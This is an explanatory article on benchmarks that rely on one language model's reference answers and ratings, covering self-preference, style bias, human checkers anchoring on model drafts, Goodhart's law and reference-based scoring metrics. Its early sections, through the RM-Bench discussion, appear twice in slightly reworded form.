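# Benchmarks built on a model's own answers and ratings: style bias, self-preference and Goodhart's law

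## What does it mean to build a benchmark on one model's answers and ratings?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Some tasks are simple to score. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, and a computer program either passes its tests or fails them. Open-ended questions, such as a request for business advice or a song title, have no single correct answer, so a person or a model has to judge how good each answer is. The judge is now often a large language model, a system like those in OpenAI's GPT series that writes text in reply to a written request (the prompt). The same model, or a close relative, may also have written the answer that serves as the standard. Such a benchmark may well measure quality, but it may also measure how much a system sounds like the model behind the benchmark.

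Builders use a model's answers and ratings largely because human work is expensive. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions from domain experts, cost over $120,000. For the paper's own benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, a model selected 500 open-ended prompts for about $500, and scoring a new system costs about $20. Benchmarks written and graded entirely by people exist but are rare. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts wrote 413 questions about European executive decisions and graded the answers by hand.

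Another reason, besides money, is that a stored answer to compare with can make a model a better grader, even when another model wrote that answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open-source models as graders and found them more accurate when they had such an answer, whichever leading model had written it. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.3% without a stored answer and 85.0% with one from Mistral-Nemo-12B, a much smaller model.

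### One question, from prompt to score

*VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for systems that read images as well as text, clearly shows the parts of such a benchmark. One of its 592 tasks pairs an image of a jeep with a request for a catchy country-song title based on the motto on its spare-wheel cover, which advises the reader to quit work, buy a ticket and get a tan. An annotator described the image in words, and from that description GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, proposed "Tan Lines & Ticket Stubs: A Love Story Unbound".

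That proposal is a reference answer, a stored answer used to judge later answers. Human checkers approved it, which makes it a human-verified reference. Across the benchmark, they marked 87.3% of GPT-4's proposals correct, and the builders discarded the rest.

The system being tested, called the candidate, writes its own title for the jeep picture. A judge, meaning a language model that scores or ranks answers, then compares that title with another one. In this benchmark the judge was again GPT-4. It read the description, the prompt and both titles, and chose the better title. It did this twice, with the order of the titles swapped, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The candidate's win rate, one of the benchmark's two scores, is the share of comparisons it wins against the references.

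Many benchmarks use the reference as an answer key instead of an opponent. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gives the judge's verdict as *v* = LLM(*q*, *r*, *c*), where *q* is the question, *r* is the reference and *c* is the candidate's answer. The score aggregates the verdicts over all questions. The candidate supplies only *c*, since the benchmark's builder fixes everything else, including the judge, before the candidate is tested.

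Arena-Hard-Auto has no answer key. It compares each candidate model's answers with the same baseline answers, which an older version of GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version, rates each pair of answers on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It rates each pair twice, once in each order, so 500 prompts yield 1,000 ratings per candidate. A statistical model turns these into a win rate. The method has merit, since Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between its ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote.

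### Where a single model can enter

There are four places: the questions, the references, the baseline answers and the ratings.

GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the references for the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026). In Arena-Hard-Auto, a milder case, people wrote the prompts, but GPT-4-Turbo rated prompts from an initial pool of 200,000 on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and the builders dropped those with low scores. A model that writes or picks the questions might favour the kind it handles well.

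A judge that compares an answer with a reference written by GPT-4 should reward matching facts, but it may also reward matching phrasing, order and emphasis. Checkers may not help with this, since they check whether a reference is right, not whether it sounds like GPT-4. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) avoided the problem by having experts draft the references for its 62 questions in neutral prose, without the bullet points and headers that mark text as a model's.

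Baseline answers work differently, because the candidate has to beat them. If the judge prefers GPT-4's style and GPT-4 wrote the baseline, candidates that write in a different style are at a disadvantage. This may have happened in the 592-item benchmark that includes the song titles, where the reference was also the opponent. LlamaAdapter-v2, a small open model, won 27.4% of its comparisons with the reference when people judged and 14.1% when GPT-4 judged. For LLaVA, another open model, the figures were 26.2% and 18.5%. Bitton and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may prefer answers close to what it would have written itself, and they acknowledge that models trained on GPT-4's outputs may have an unfair advantage. The evidence is suggestive at best, since people and GPT-4 did not judge the same set of comparisons. GPT-4 also ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, and a disadvantage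 that all the candidates share would not change their ranking.

A model's bias enters a benchmark most directly through its ratings. A judge may rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants, a tendency called self-preference that researchers have measured many times. The evaluation is circular when the same model, or a close relative, helps produce the answers and also scores them. The ERI builders tried to avoid this by using three models as judges, each from a different provider.

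### RM-Bench and its builders' warning

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) noticed the problem in their own benchmark, *RM-Bench*. It tests reward models, which score the quality of answers and which developers use to train other models. Each item has a prompt, a correct answer and a faulty one, and the reward model passes if it scores the correct answer higher. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, including the faulty ones. A fault could be as small as writing "entanglement" instead of "superposition" in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Human annotators checked the chat answers, while unit tests and known solutions determined which code and mathematics answers were correct.

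In an appendix, the builders warn that a reward model built on GPT-4o might prefer its own style. In their defence, they say that none of the reward models they tested was based on GPT-4o, that using GPT-4 models to build benchmarks and judge answers is common practice, and that they planned to add answers from other models, including Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

The appeal to common practice fails because a whole field can share a bias. The point about the tested models is better but narrow, since a reward model can learn GPT-4's preferences from its ratings even if it isn't built on GPT-4. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) raises this problem with RewardBench, an older benchmark in which GPT-4's judgments determined which answer counted as correct for some prompts.

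The same paper gives a stronger defence of RM-Bench than the benchmark's builders did. If one model writes both answers in a pair, a preference for that model's style does not help in choosing between them. This seems right to us as a matter of design, but it does not cover every item. For harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the dangerous replies.

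## What does it mean to build a benchmark on one model's answers and ratings?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Some tasks are simple to score, since a multiple-choice question has one right letter and a computer program either passes its tests or fails them. Open-ended questions, such as a request for business advice or a song title, have no answer key, so someone has to read the answers and decide how good they are. That job is now often given to a large language model, a system like those in OpenAI's GPT series that writes text in reply to a written request (the prompt). The same model, or a close relative, may also have written the answer that serves as the standard. Such a benchmark may well measure quality, but it may also measure how much a system sounds like the model behind the benchmark.

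Builders use a model's answers and ratings largely because people are expensive. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the cost of GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions from domain experts, at over $120,000. A model selected the 500 open-ended prompts for their own benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, for about $500, and scoring a new system costs about $20. All-human benchmarks are rare. One is *EuroExec* (2026), for which experts wrote 413 questions about European executive decisions and graded the answers by hand.

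Besides saving money, a stored answer written by one model can make another model a better grader by giving it something to compare with. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open-source models as graders and found them more accurate with such an answer than without, whichever leading model supplied it. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.3% without a stored answer and 85.0% with one from Mistral-Nemo-12B, a much smaller model.

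### One question, from prompt to score

*VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark of 592 tasks for systems that read images as well as text. One task shows a jeep whose spare-wheel cover carries the advice to quit work, buy a ticket and get a tan. The prompt asks for a catchy country-song title based on that advice. An annotator wrote a description of the image, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, read the description and proposed "Tan Lines & Ticket Stubs: A Love Story Unbound".

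That proposal is a reference answer, a stored answer that later answers are compared with. It is a human-verified reference because human checkers approved it. Across the benchmark, they marked 87.3% of GPT-4's proposals correct, and the builders discarded the rest.

The system being tested, called the candidate, is shown the jeep and writes its own title. A judge, a language model that scores or ranks answers, then compares the candidate's title with another one. In this benchmark the judge was again GPT-4. It read the description, the prompt and the two titles, and chose the better title. It did this twice, with the titles in swapped order the second time, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The candidate's win rate, one of the benchmark's two scores, is the share of comparisons it wins against the references.

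Many benchmarks use the reference as an answer key instead of an opponent. In the notation of *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), the judge takes a question *q*, a reference *r* and the candidate's answer *c*, and returns a verdict *v* = LLM(*q*, *r*, *c*). The score aggregates the verdicts over all questions. The candidate supplies only *c*, and the builder fixes everything else, including the judge, before the candidate is tested.

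Arena-Hard-Auto has no answer key. It compares each candidate model's answer to a prompt with a baseline answer, which is the same for every candidate and was written by an older version of GPT-4. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version, rates the pair on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It does this twice for each of the 500 prompts, with the order of the answers swapped, and a statistical model turns the resulting 1,000 ratings per candidate into a win rate. Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between the benchmark's results and the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote.

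### Where a single model can enter

There are four places: the questions, the references, the baseline answers and the ratings.

GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the reference answers for the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026). Arena-Hard-Auto is a milder case because people wrote its prompts. Its builders started with a pool of 200,000, had GPT-4-Turbo rate prompts on seven qualities such as specificity and complexity, and dropped those that scored low. A model that writes or picks the questions might favour the kind it handles well.

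A judge that compares an answer with a reference written by GPT-4 is meant to reward the same facts, but it may also reward the same phrasing, order and emphasis. Having the references checked does not obviously help, since checkers assess whether a reference is right and not whether it sounds like GPT-4. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) addressed the problem by having experts draft the references for its 62 questions in neutral prose, without the bullet points and headers typical of models.

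Baseline answers work differently, because the candidate has to beat them. If the judge prefers GPT-4's style and GPT-4 wrote the baseline, every candidate with a different style starts with a handicap. This may have happened in the image benchmark, which used the reference answers as the baseline. LlamaAdapter-v2, a small open model, won 27.4% of its comparisons with the reference when people judged and 14.1% when GPT-4 did. LLaVA, another open model, won 26.2% and 18.5%. Bitton and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may prefer answers close to what it would have written itself, and they concede that models trained on GPT-4's outputs may have an unfair advantage. The evidence is only suggestive, since people and GPT-4 did not judge the same set of comparisons. A handicap shared equally by all the candidates would not change their ranking, and GPT-4 did rank the systems in nearly the same order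 as people did.

A model's bias can enter a benchmark most directly through its ratings. A model acting as judge may rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Researchers call this self-preference and have documented it in experiments. The evaluation is circular when the same model, or a closely related one, helps to produce the answers and also scores them.

### RM-Bench and its builders' warning

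Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) noticed the problem in their own benchmark, *RM-Bench*. It tests reward models, which score answers for quality and which developers use to train other models. Each item has a prompt, a correct answer and a faulty one, and the reward model passes if it scores the correct answer higher. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, including the faulty ones. A fault could be as small as "entanglement" in place of "superposition" in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Human annotators checked the chat answers, while unit tests and known solutions determined which code and mathematics answers were correct.

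In an appendix, the builders warn that a reward model built on GPT-4o might prefer its own style. In their defence, they say that none of the reward models they tested was based on GPT-4o, that using GPT-4 models to build benchmarks and judge answers is common practice, and that they planned to add answers from other models, including Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

The appeal to common practice fails because a whole field can share a bias. The point about the tested models is better but narrow, since a reward model that isn't built on GPT-4 can still pick up GPT-4's preferences by learning from its ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) makes this criticism of RewardBench, an older benchmark that used GPT-4 to decide which answer was correct for some prompts.

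The same paper supplies a stronger defence of RM-Bench than the appendix does. If one model writes both answers in a pair, a preference for that model's style gives little help in choosing between them. This applies to most of the benchmark, but for harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the dangerous replies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) drew its answers from 20 models, a precaution that RM-Bench had put off. It also found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were trained from.

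### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law explains only some of the problems with a benchmark built on one model's answers and ratings, because it describes what happens once a measure is used for control or as a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The popular wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

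*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four variants.

- **Regressional:** a proxy contains error, so whoever selects for a high score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
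- **Extremal:** selection pushes the score to extreme values, where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between score and goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.
- **Adversarial:** another party with its own aims works on the score, like the people who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant of Goodhart's law does not feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very wide. But even this variant arises only when people use the measure to select something.

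A Goodhart effect can begin only when somebody picks a system by its score or trains one to raise it. A judge's bias toward GPT-4's style is present from the start, even when the builder scores systems whose developers have never heard of the benchmark. Adding questions averages out random error but does not remove this bias, because it is consistent across questions.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a benchmark works like this:

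score = quality + *b* × similarity

Similarity measures resemblance to the model behind the benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1. The number *b* is how much full resemblance adds to the score when quality stays the same. We hold quality fixed because a strong model's answers are worth resembling partly for their accuracy, which counts as quality. This example uses *b* = 10.

System A has quality 70 and similarity 0.9, so it scores 70 + 10 × 0.9 = 79. System B has quality 74 and similarity 0.4, so it scores 74 + 10 × 0.4 = 78. A ranks above B even though B is better, and this happens without anyone cheating or even trying to do well on the benchmark.

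In general, the better system B loses to A whenever

*b* × (similarity of A − similarity of B) > quality of B − quality of A.

Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 4, so A wins. If *b* were below 8, B would have won. A modest bias can therefore reverse the order of two systems that are close in quality, but not of two that are far apart. This matters because the systems at the top of a ranking tend to be close.

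*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* argues that systematic errors in its references affect all models equally and therefore cannot distort the ranking. That is true if all candidates are equally similar to the references, but not if one of them shares the reference writer's errors or habits and another does not. The paper adds that the reference writer, the candidates and the three judges share no training pipeline. This makes it less likely that some candidates are much more similar to the references than others, but models can come to write alike without a common pipeline.

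Style can affect scores enough to change the order of prominent models in a real ranking. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, adjusted its ranking for answer length and for formatting such as headers, bold type and lists. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The voters were people, though, and the adjustment covered length and formatting, not resemblance to one particular model.

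Suppose B's developer sees the scores and retrains B to write like the model behind the benchmark, matching its length, headings and phrasing but changing nothing else. Similarity rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and quality stays at 74, so the score rises from 78 to 83 even though B's answers are no better. This is an adversarial Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, because the developer has found a cause of the score that the builder overlooked.

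The ranking is now correct, with B at 83 and A at 79, but the 5 points B gained don't represent progress. If every developer copied the style to the same degree, the similarity term would be equal for all and wouldn't affect the comparison. Until then, a developer who doesn't copy the style is at a disadvantage.

Copying can also do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. B's retraining so far resembles the weak form. Suppose instead that imitation lowers the quality of B's answers from 74 to 71. The score is then 71 + 9 = 80, still 2 points higher than before the retraining. With *b* at 10 and a similarity gain of 0.5, the score rises as long as quality falls by less than 5 points.

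## How much of the model remains after people check its reference answers?

Checking an answer leaves a person fewer choices than writing one. Someone titling a country song about the jeep's spare-wheel cover could come up with almost anything, but someone checking "Tan Lines & Ticket Stubs: A Love Story Unbound" only has to decide whether it is acceptable, and it is. GPT-4 chose the colon, the alliteration and the love story, and a checker would have no reason to remove them because none of them is a mistake.

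Longer answers work the same way. Checkers remove false statements but tend to leave wording, order, length and emphasis alone, and when several answers are valid, they have no reason to overrule the model's choice. They may also be prone to anchoring, a bias that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who see a value before making a judgment tend to end up close to it, so a checker who sees the model's answer first can approve one they would not have given themselves.

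How much of the model's text remains depends on what the checkers are allowed to do. In the benchmark with the song title, they could only accept or reject answers, so the remaining references are GPT-4's own text. Other benchmark builders let people rewrite the answers, so the amount of model text that remains has to be measured.

### What editors keep

Doctors now edit model-written drafts, so researchers can compare the edited versions with what doctors write unaided. In *The effect of using a large language model*, physicians who answered patients' messages on their own wrote 34 words on average. A model's drafts averaged 169 words and the physicians' edited versions averaged 160, so editing closed 9 words of a 135-word gap. The physicians had good reason to read closely, since they saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments of the drafts.

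The model's tone can also survive editing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a primary care trial in which some physicians made substantive edits to GPT-4's drafts but kept the pleasantries. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words. That figure excludes the many drafts that physicians ignored. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in live pilots used the drafts and that nearly all drafts needed edits before sending.

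Editors may keep a model's text because it is good. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, gave junior doctors two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by a physician and one by a GPT-based tool. The doctors did not know who had written which, and they had three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. After editing, the model's summaries were still longer and senior doctors rated them more complete, but the summaries also contained slightly more invented or wrong details, a difference of about one point on a scale from −10 to 10. So the doctors left in some of the model's strengths and some of its errors. They also kept more than half of what the physicians had written, which suggests that editing preserves a good deal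 of any draft.

How much people change a text also depends on their instructions. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, studied over 30 professional English-to-Czech translators. When translators could freely edit one system's output, their final text had a similarity of 0.80 to it, where 1 means identical. When reviewers received the same unedited output and were told to fix only true errors, the similarity was 0.92. They changed a human translation slightly more, with a similarity of 0.87. Checking a reference answer is closer to the reviewers' task than to free editing.

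People who check reference answers probably keep more of the text when a better model wrote it. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians how much editing various drafts would need, on a four-point scale where lower means less. Drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41, against 2.38 for drafts from the hospital's standard software. These scores are the clinicians' impressions, and nobody measured actual edits.

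### What checking does to a model's score

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether showing a model's suggestions to human labellers changes benchmark scores, in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. The workers labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme. The main data set came from New York and concerned COVID-19, with 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. A smaller replication used conversations from Boston. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from each city, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Control groups worked unaided, while other groups could accept or ignore suggestions from GPT-4 or the open model Llama 3.1 70B.

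In the New York data, the unaided majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. When people could see the suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

The effect on GPT-4's measured performance was large. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's labels that the model found):

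F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model applies a theme to 10 excerpts, people apply it to 8, and 6 excerpts are on both lists. Precision is 6/10, or 0.6, recall is 6/8, or 0.75, and F1 is about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaged over the 20 themes, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

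The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, and workers with GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

This may not all be bias. The workers with suggestions were no faster than the control group and failed comprehension checks about as often, so they were probably reading the excerpts. Unaided crowdworkers also agreed rather poorly with one another, and a model can detect things that people miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a data set about the attributes of speakers, has an Italian example in which annotators overlooked that "this doesn't look vegetarian" is evidence about the speaker's diet, but the model detected it. *WhoSaidIt* still showed annotators the model's labels only after a first independent judgment, to reduce the risk of anchoring.

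Because the themes are subjective, we can't independently tell how much of the rise from .47 to .79 is correction and how much is anchoring. The experiment is also weak evidence about experts who check facts, since its participants were crowdworkers sorting remarks into categories with unclear boundaries. It does show that a high agreement rate means little if people could see the model's answer first. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators corrected a model's emotion labels on 40 texts and agreed with the model 70–80% of the time. The researchers then tried hiding the labels, but went back to showing them for the next 160 texts.

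### Two parsers and three answer keys

Specialists also anchor on the answers they are correcting. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied this in parsing, the task of deciding which other word each word in a sentence depends on, and how, for instance as subject or object. The annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and several more of practice. They made three answer keys for 360 sentences written by learners of English: one by correcting another student's work, and one each by correcting the output of two parsing programs, Turbo and RBG. They did not know whose work they were correcting.

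The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser matched the key on both the dependency and its type.

| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human work | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers are level on the human key, but each beats the other by three or four points on the key that started from its own output. This is the same reversal as in the worked example with systems A and B, but with real data. A program scored the parsers by counting matches, so the bias came entirely from the references and not from a judge's preference for one style.

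Each parser also scores more than two points higher on the other parser's key than on the human one. Both were trained on the same collection of parsed sentences and presumably picked up shared tendencies from it, which the students did not correct.

Anchoring biased the keys and also made them worse. Where the human key and a parser-based key differed, another student ranked the options without knowing their source. They preferred the human key in 62–64% of cases against the Turbo key and in 57–61% against the RBG key, depending on the kind of decision.

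Another study of the same task, *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), found little harm. Four annotators parsed Czech sentences, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a parser's output. They got 94.5% of words right from scratch and 95.0% with the parser's help, a difference well within the margin of error. They also worked faster and more consistently with its help.

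The two results can be reconciled. The Czech parser was about 91% accurate before correction, while Turbo and RBG were about 82% accurate on the learners' sentences, so the Czech annotators had fewer errors to inherit. Mikulová and colleagues also measured annotation quality, but did not test whether the parser would score higher against annotations that began as its own output. Annotators who correct a parser's output can be as accurate as those who start from scratch and still lean toward the parser in the cases they get wrong. Their greater consistency does not rule this out, because people who start from the same draft will agree more even if the draft is wrong.

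### A better translator with a worse score

Most open-ended benchmarks store prose rather than the labels that parsers produce. The closest test with prose references comes from Amazon's translation service, in *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026). It used 24,220 English segments with Hindi post-edits, which are translations that people made by correcting an older system's output. *StalePO* counted the changes needed to turn each post-edit into the old system's version and into a translation by a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. The post-edit was closer to the old system's version in 55.3% of segments and to the newer model's in 23.7%, with the rest tied.

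Part of that gap may exist because the old system already wrote more like a human translator. Translations written from scratch would settle this, but there weren't any. Still, the natural explanation is that people corrected parts of the old system's text and left the rest unchanged.

The researchers then trained GPT-OSS in several ways and scored the results on 5,000 new segments. Their own method, also called StalePO, raised the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks by 14.9 percentage points, more than any other method. But it came last on COMET, chrF and BLEU, which compare a translation with a reference, here a post-edit. A version of the model trained to reproduce post-edits gained 8.4 points on BLEU but only 1.8 points on the quality checks. In one typical case, Amazon's style guide specified the English word "enter" in Hindi letters, but the post-edits had a formal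 Hindi verb, so the metrics penalised the translation that followed the guide.

The details weaken this striking result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the translation quality. Professional translators reviewed 2,000 segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points, but they compared StalePO only with the original model, not with its rivals. Style and fluency improved a lot, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to the judge and 3.5 according to the translators, so a metric that gave StalePO a lower score was partly right.

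The comparison was also uneven by design. One method was trained on post-edits and then scored against post-edits, while StalePO trains a model to move away from both the old outputs and the post-edits. Finally, the old system was an ordinary translation program. People would have less to correct in a frontier model's references, so more of the model's wording would remain, but that wording might also lower a good rival's score by less.

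### Errors that checkers miss

People who check a model's answers can miss mistakes because of the style in which the answers are written. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, to answer either with authority or with caution, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The crowdworkers found factual errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers, while the researchers, who checked a sample carefully themselves, found them in 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The authoritative answers were wrong about twice as often, but the crowdworkers caught fewer of their errors.

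Today's leading models make fewer mistakes than those earlier models did, and a subject expert would be harder to fool than a crowdworker. But a confident, fluent reference can still mislead an expert, so some errors will get through.

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* claims that such errors affect all the ranked candidates equally, and it also argues that bad references would be detectable. The second argument matters because people have not verified GPT-5 Mini's references, although the paper plans for experts to check a subset. If a reference were wrong, the argument goes, strong models would disagree with it and the judges would mark them down. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 out of 5 on 68.8% of the questions. Strong models scored 3 or lower on only 1.7%, which the paper treats as an upper bound on the share of references with invented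 content.

This works for errors that only the reference writer makes. If GPT-5 Mini gets the density of steel wrong and the three strong models get it right, all three lose marks and the question stands out. If they make the same mistake, they agree with the reference and score well, so the error goes unnoticed. The 1.7% therefore covers only errors that strong models don't share, and it can't be an upper bound on the total.

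Models share judgments that people don't. In the theme-labelling experiment, Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's labels had an F1 of .62 against GPT-4's labels but .44 against those of unaided people, even though the two models come from different developers. If GPT-4's labels had been the answer key, this agreement would have looked like evidence that the key was sound.

The claim that errors affect every model equally is also doubtful. Berzak and colleagues found that a parser gained about twice as much or more from a key based on its own output as from one based on its rival's. In the engineering benchmark, GPT-5 is the model most likely to have such an advantage, because its smaller sibling, GPT-5 Mini, wrote the references. GPT-5 came first with 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. It may well have been the best of the seven models, but the scores don't show whether the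 references also favored it. The builders' assurance about separate training pipelines is hard to accept for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. They also point out that the ranking was stable across the three judges, but all three judges read the same references, so averaging their scores doesn't remove any bias in those references.

Agreement between models is decent evidence that an answer is acceptable, though. When only one parser chose differently from the human key, the student who ranked the options preferred the human version 74–85% of the time. When both parsers made the same choice against the key, the student preferred the human version only 52–58% of the time. Agreement is much weaker evidence that people would have given that answer, and a candidate that makes a different but equally acceptable choice still loses the mark.

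### One right answer or many

The danger is smallest when a question has one answer that somebody can check without relying on the model. An engineer can redo a calculation, and a program can compare the final number and its unit and ignore the surrounding prose. It then doesn't matter whether GPT-5 Mini or a professor wrote the solution. Anchoring has little effect as long as the engineer redoes the calculation instead of reading the model's version and finding it plausible.

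A design question in the same benchmark may have dozens of defensible answers. The reference answer reflects one choice of method, one order of priorities and one view of which risks to mention. An expert who would have written something quite different could still approve every sentence. More checking won't remove these choices, because they aren't errors. Parsing lies somewhere in between, since detailed guidelines settle most decisions but a draft can still influence the rest.

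Style bias can still affect grading on a question with a single right answer if the judge reads the whole reference, because the explanation around the answer is still in the model's words.

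## When does scoring against a reference reward resemblance to it?

Any rule that scores answers against a reference must reward some kind of resemblance to it. The bias is the extra credit for sharing the reference's wording, length or order, which is the term *b* × similarity in the earlier formula. Its size depends a good deal on the scoring rule. Most benchmarks use exact match, word overlap, a learned measure of similarity, or a judge that reads the reference.

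### Exact match

Under the simplest rule, a program compares the candidate's final answer with the stored one and gives a point if they match. Better programs ignore differences that don't change the answer, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. For code, the program usually runs the candidate's solution on test cases without using the reference solution. Neither method scores the explanation around an answer, so a candidate can't gain by imitating the prose style of the model whose answers the benchmark uses.

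The form of the final answer can still matter. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different scorers recognise correct answers, using 1,000 reasoning questions with one correct and one incorrect response each, so guessing would score 50%. Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based program, correctly judged 85.6% of the numerical answers, but only 75.6% of the algebraic expressions and 51.6% of the answers in words. A program designed for mathematics can't easily tell that two differently worded phrases mean the same thing. A correct answer is therefore more likely to be accepted if it happens to use the reference's notation or wording.

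Exact match also rewards a candidate for making the same choices as the reference, which is why each parser scored higher against the answer key that started from its own output.

### Word overlap

Translations and summaries have no single correct wording, so researchers have long scored them by counting the words they share with a reference. One common version is

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

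This is the F1 score from the theme-labelling experiment, applied to words. A word that appears twice in both texts counts twice.

Suppose the question is why a beam failed, and the reference is the nine-word sentence "The beam failed because the load exceeded its capacity". The table shows the scores of three invented answers.

| Answer | Words | Shared words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beam broke because the load exceeded its capacity. | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
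| The beam broke under more weight than it could carry. | 10 | 2 | 0.21 |
| The beam failed before the load exceeded its capacity. | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |

The first two answers are equally correct, but the first scores about four times as high because it shares the reference's wording. The third scores the same as the first, even though it wrongly says that the beam failed while the load was still within its capacity.

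ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, includes this formula. BLEU, for many years the standard metric in translation, is even more sensitive to phrasing because it counts shared sequences of up to four words. For example, the first answer shares six of its eight two-word sequences with the reference, and the second shares one of its nine.

Translation researchers ran into this problem before language models were writing references. Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, trained a model to edit machine translations to read more naturally. They machine-translated German news text into English and back, and trained the model to recover the original. They then used it to edit English-to-German translations, and scored the translations before and after editing.

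Their test sets had two halves. In one half, the German references were human translations of English news. In the other, the references were original German news text, which people had translated into English to provide the source sentences. These are the results before and after editing on the 2016 test set, with the ratings by crowdworkers:

| German references | BLEU | Fluency (out of 5) | Accuracy |
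|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | 38.2 → 32.2 | 4.49 → 4.59 | 94.4% → 95.0% |
| Originally German | 29.9 → 35.7 | 4.65 → 4.77 | 95.6% → 98.4% |

The crowdworkers preferred the edited text in both halves, but BLEU fell by 6 points where the references were translations. Translated text differs measurably from text originally written in the same language, and BLEU probably fell because the edits removed traces of translation that the references also had.

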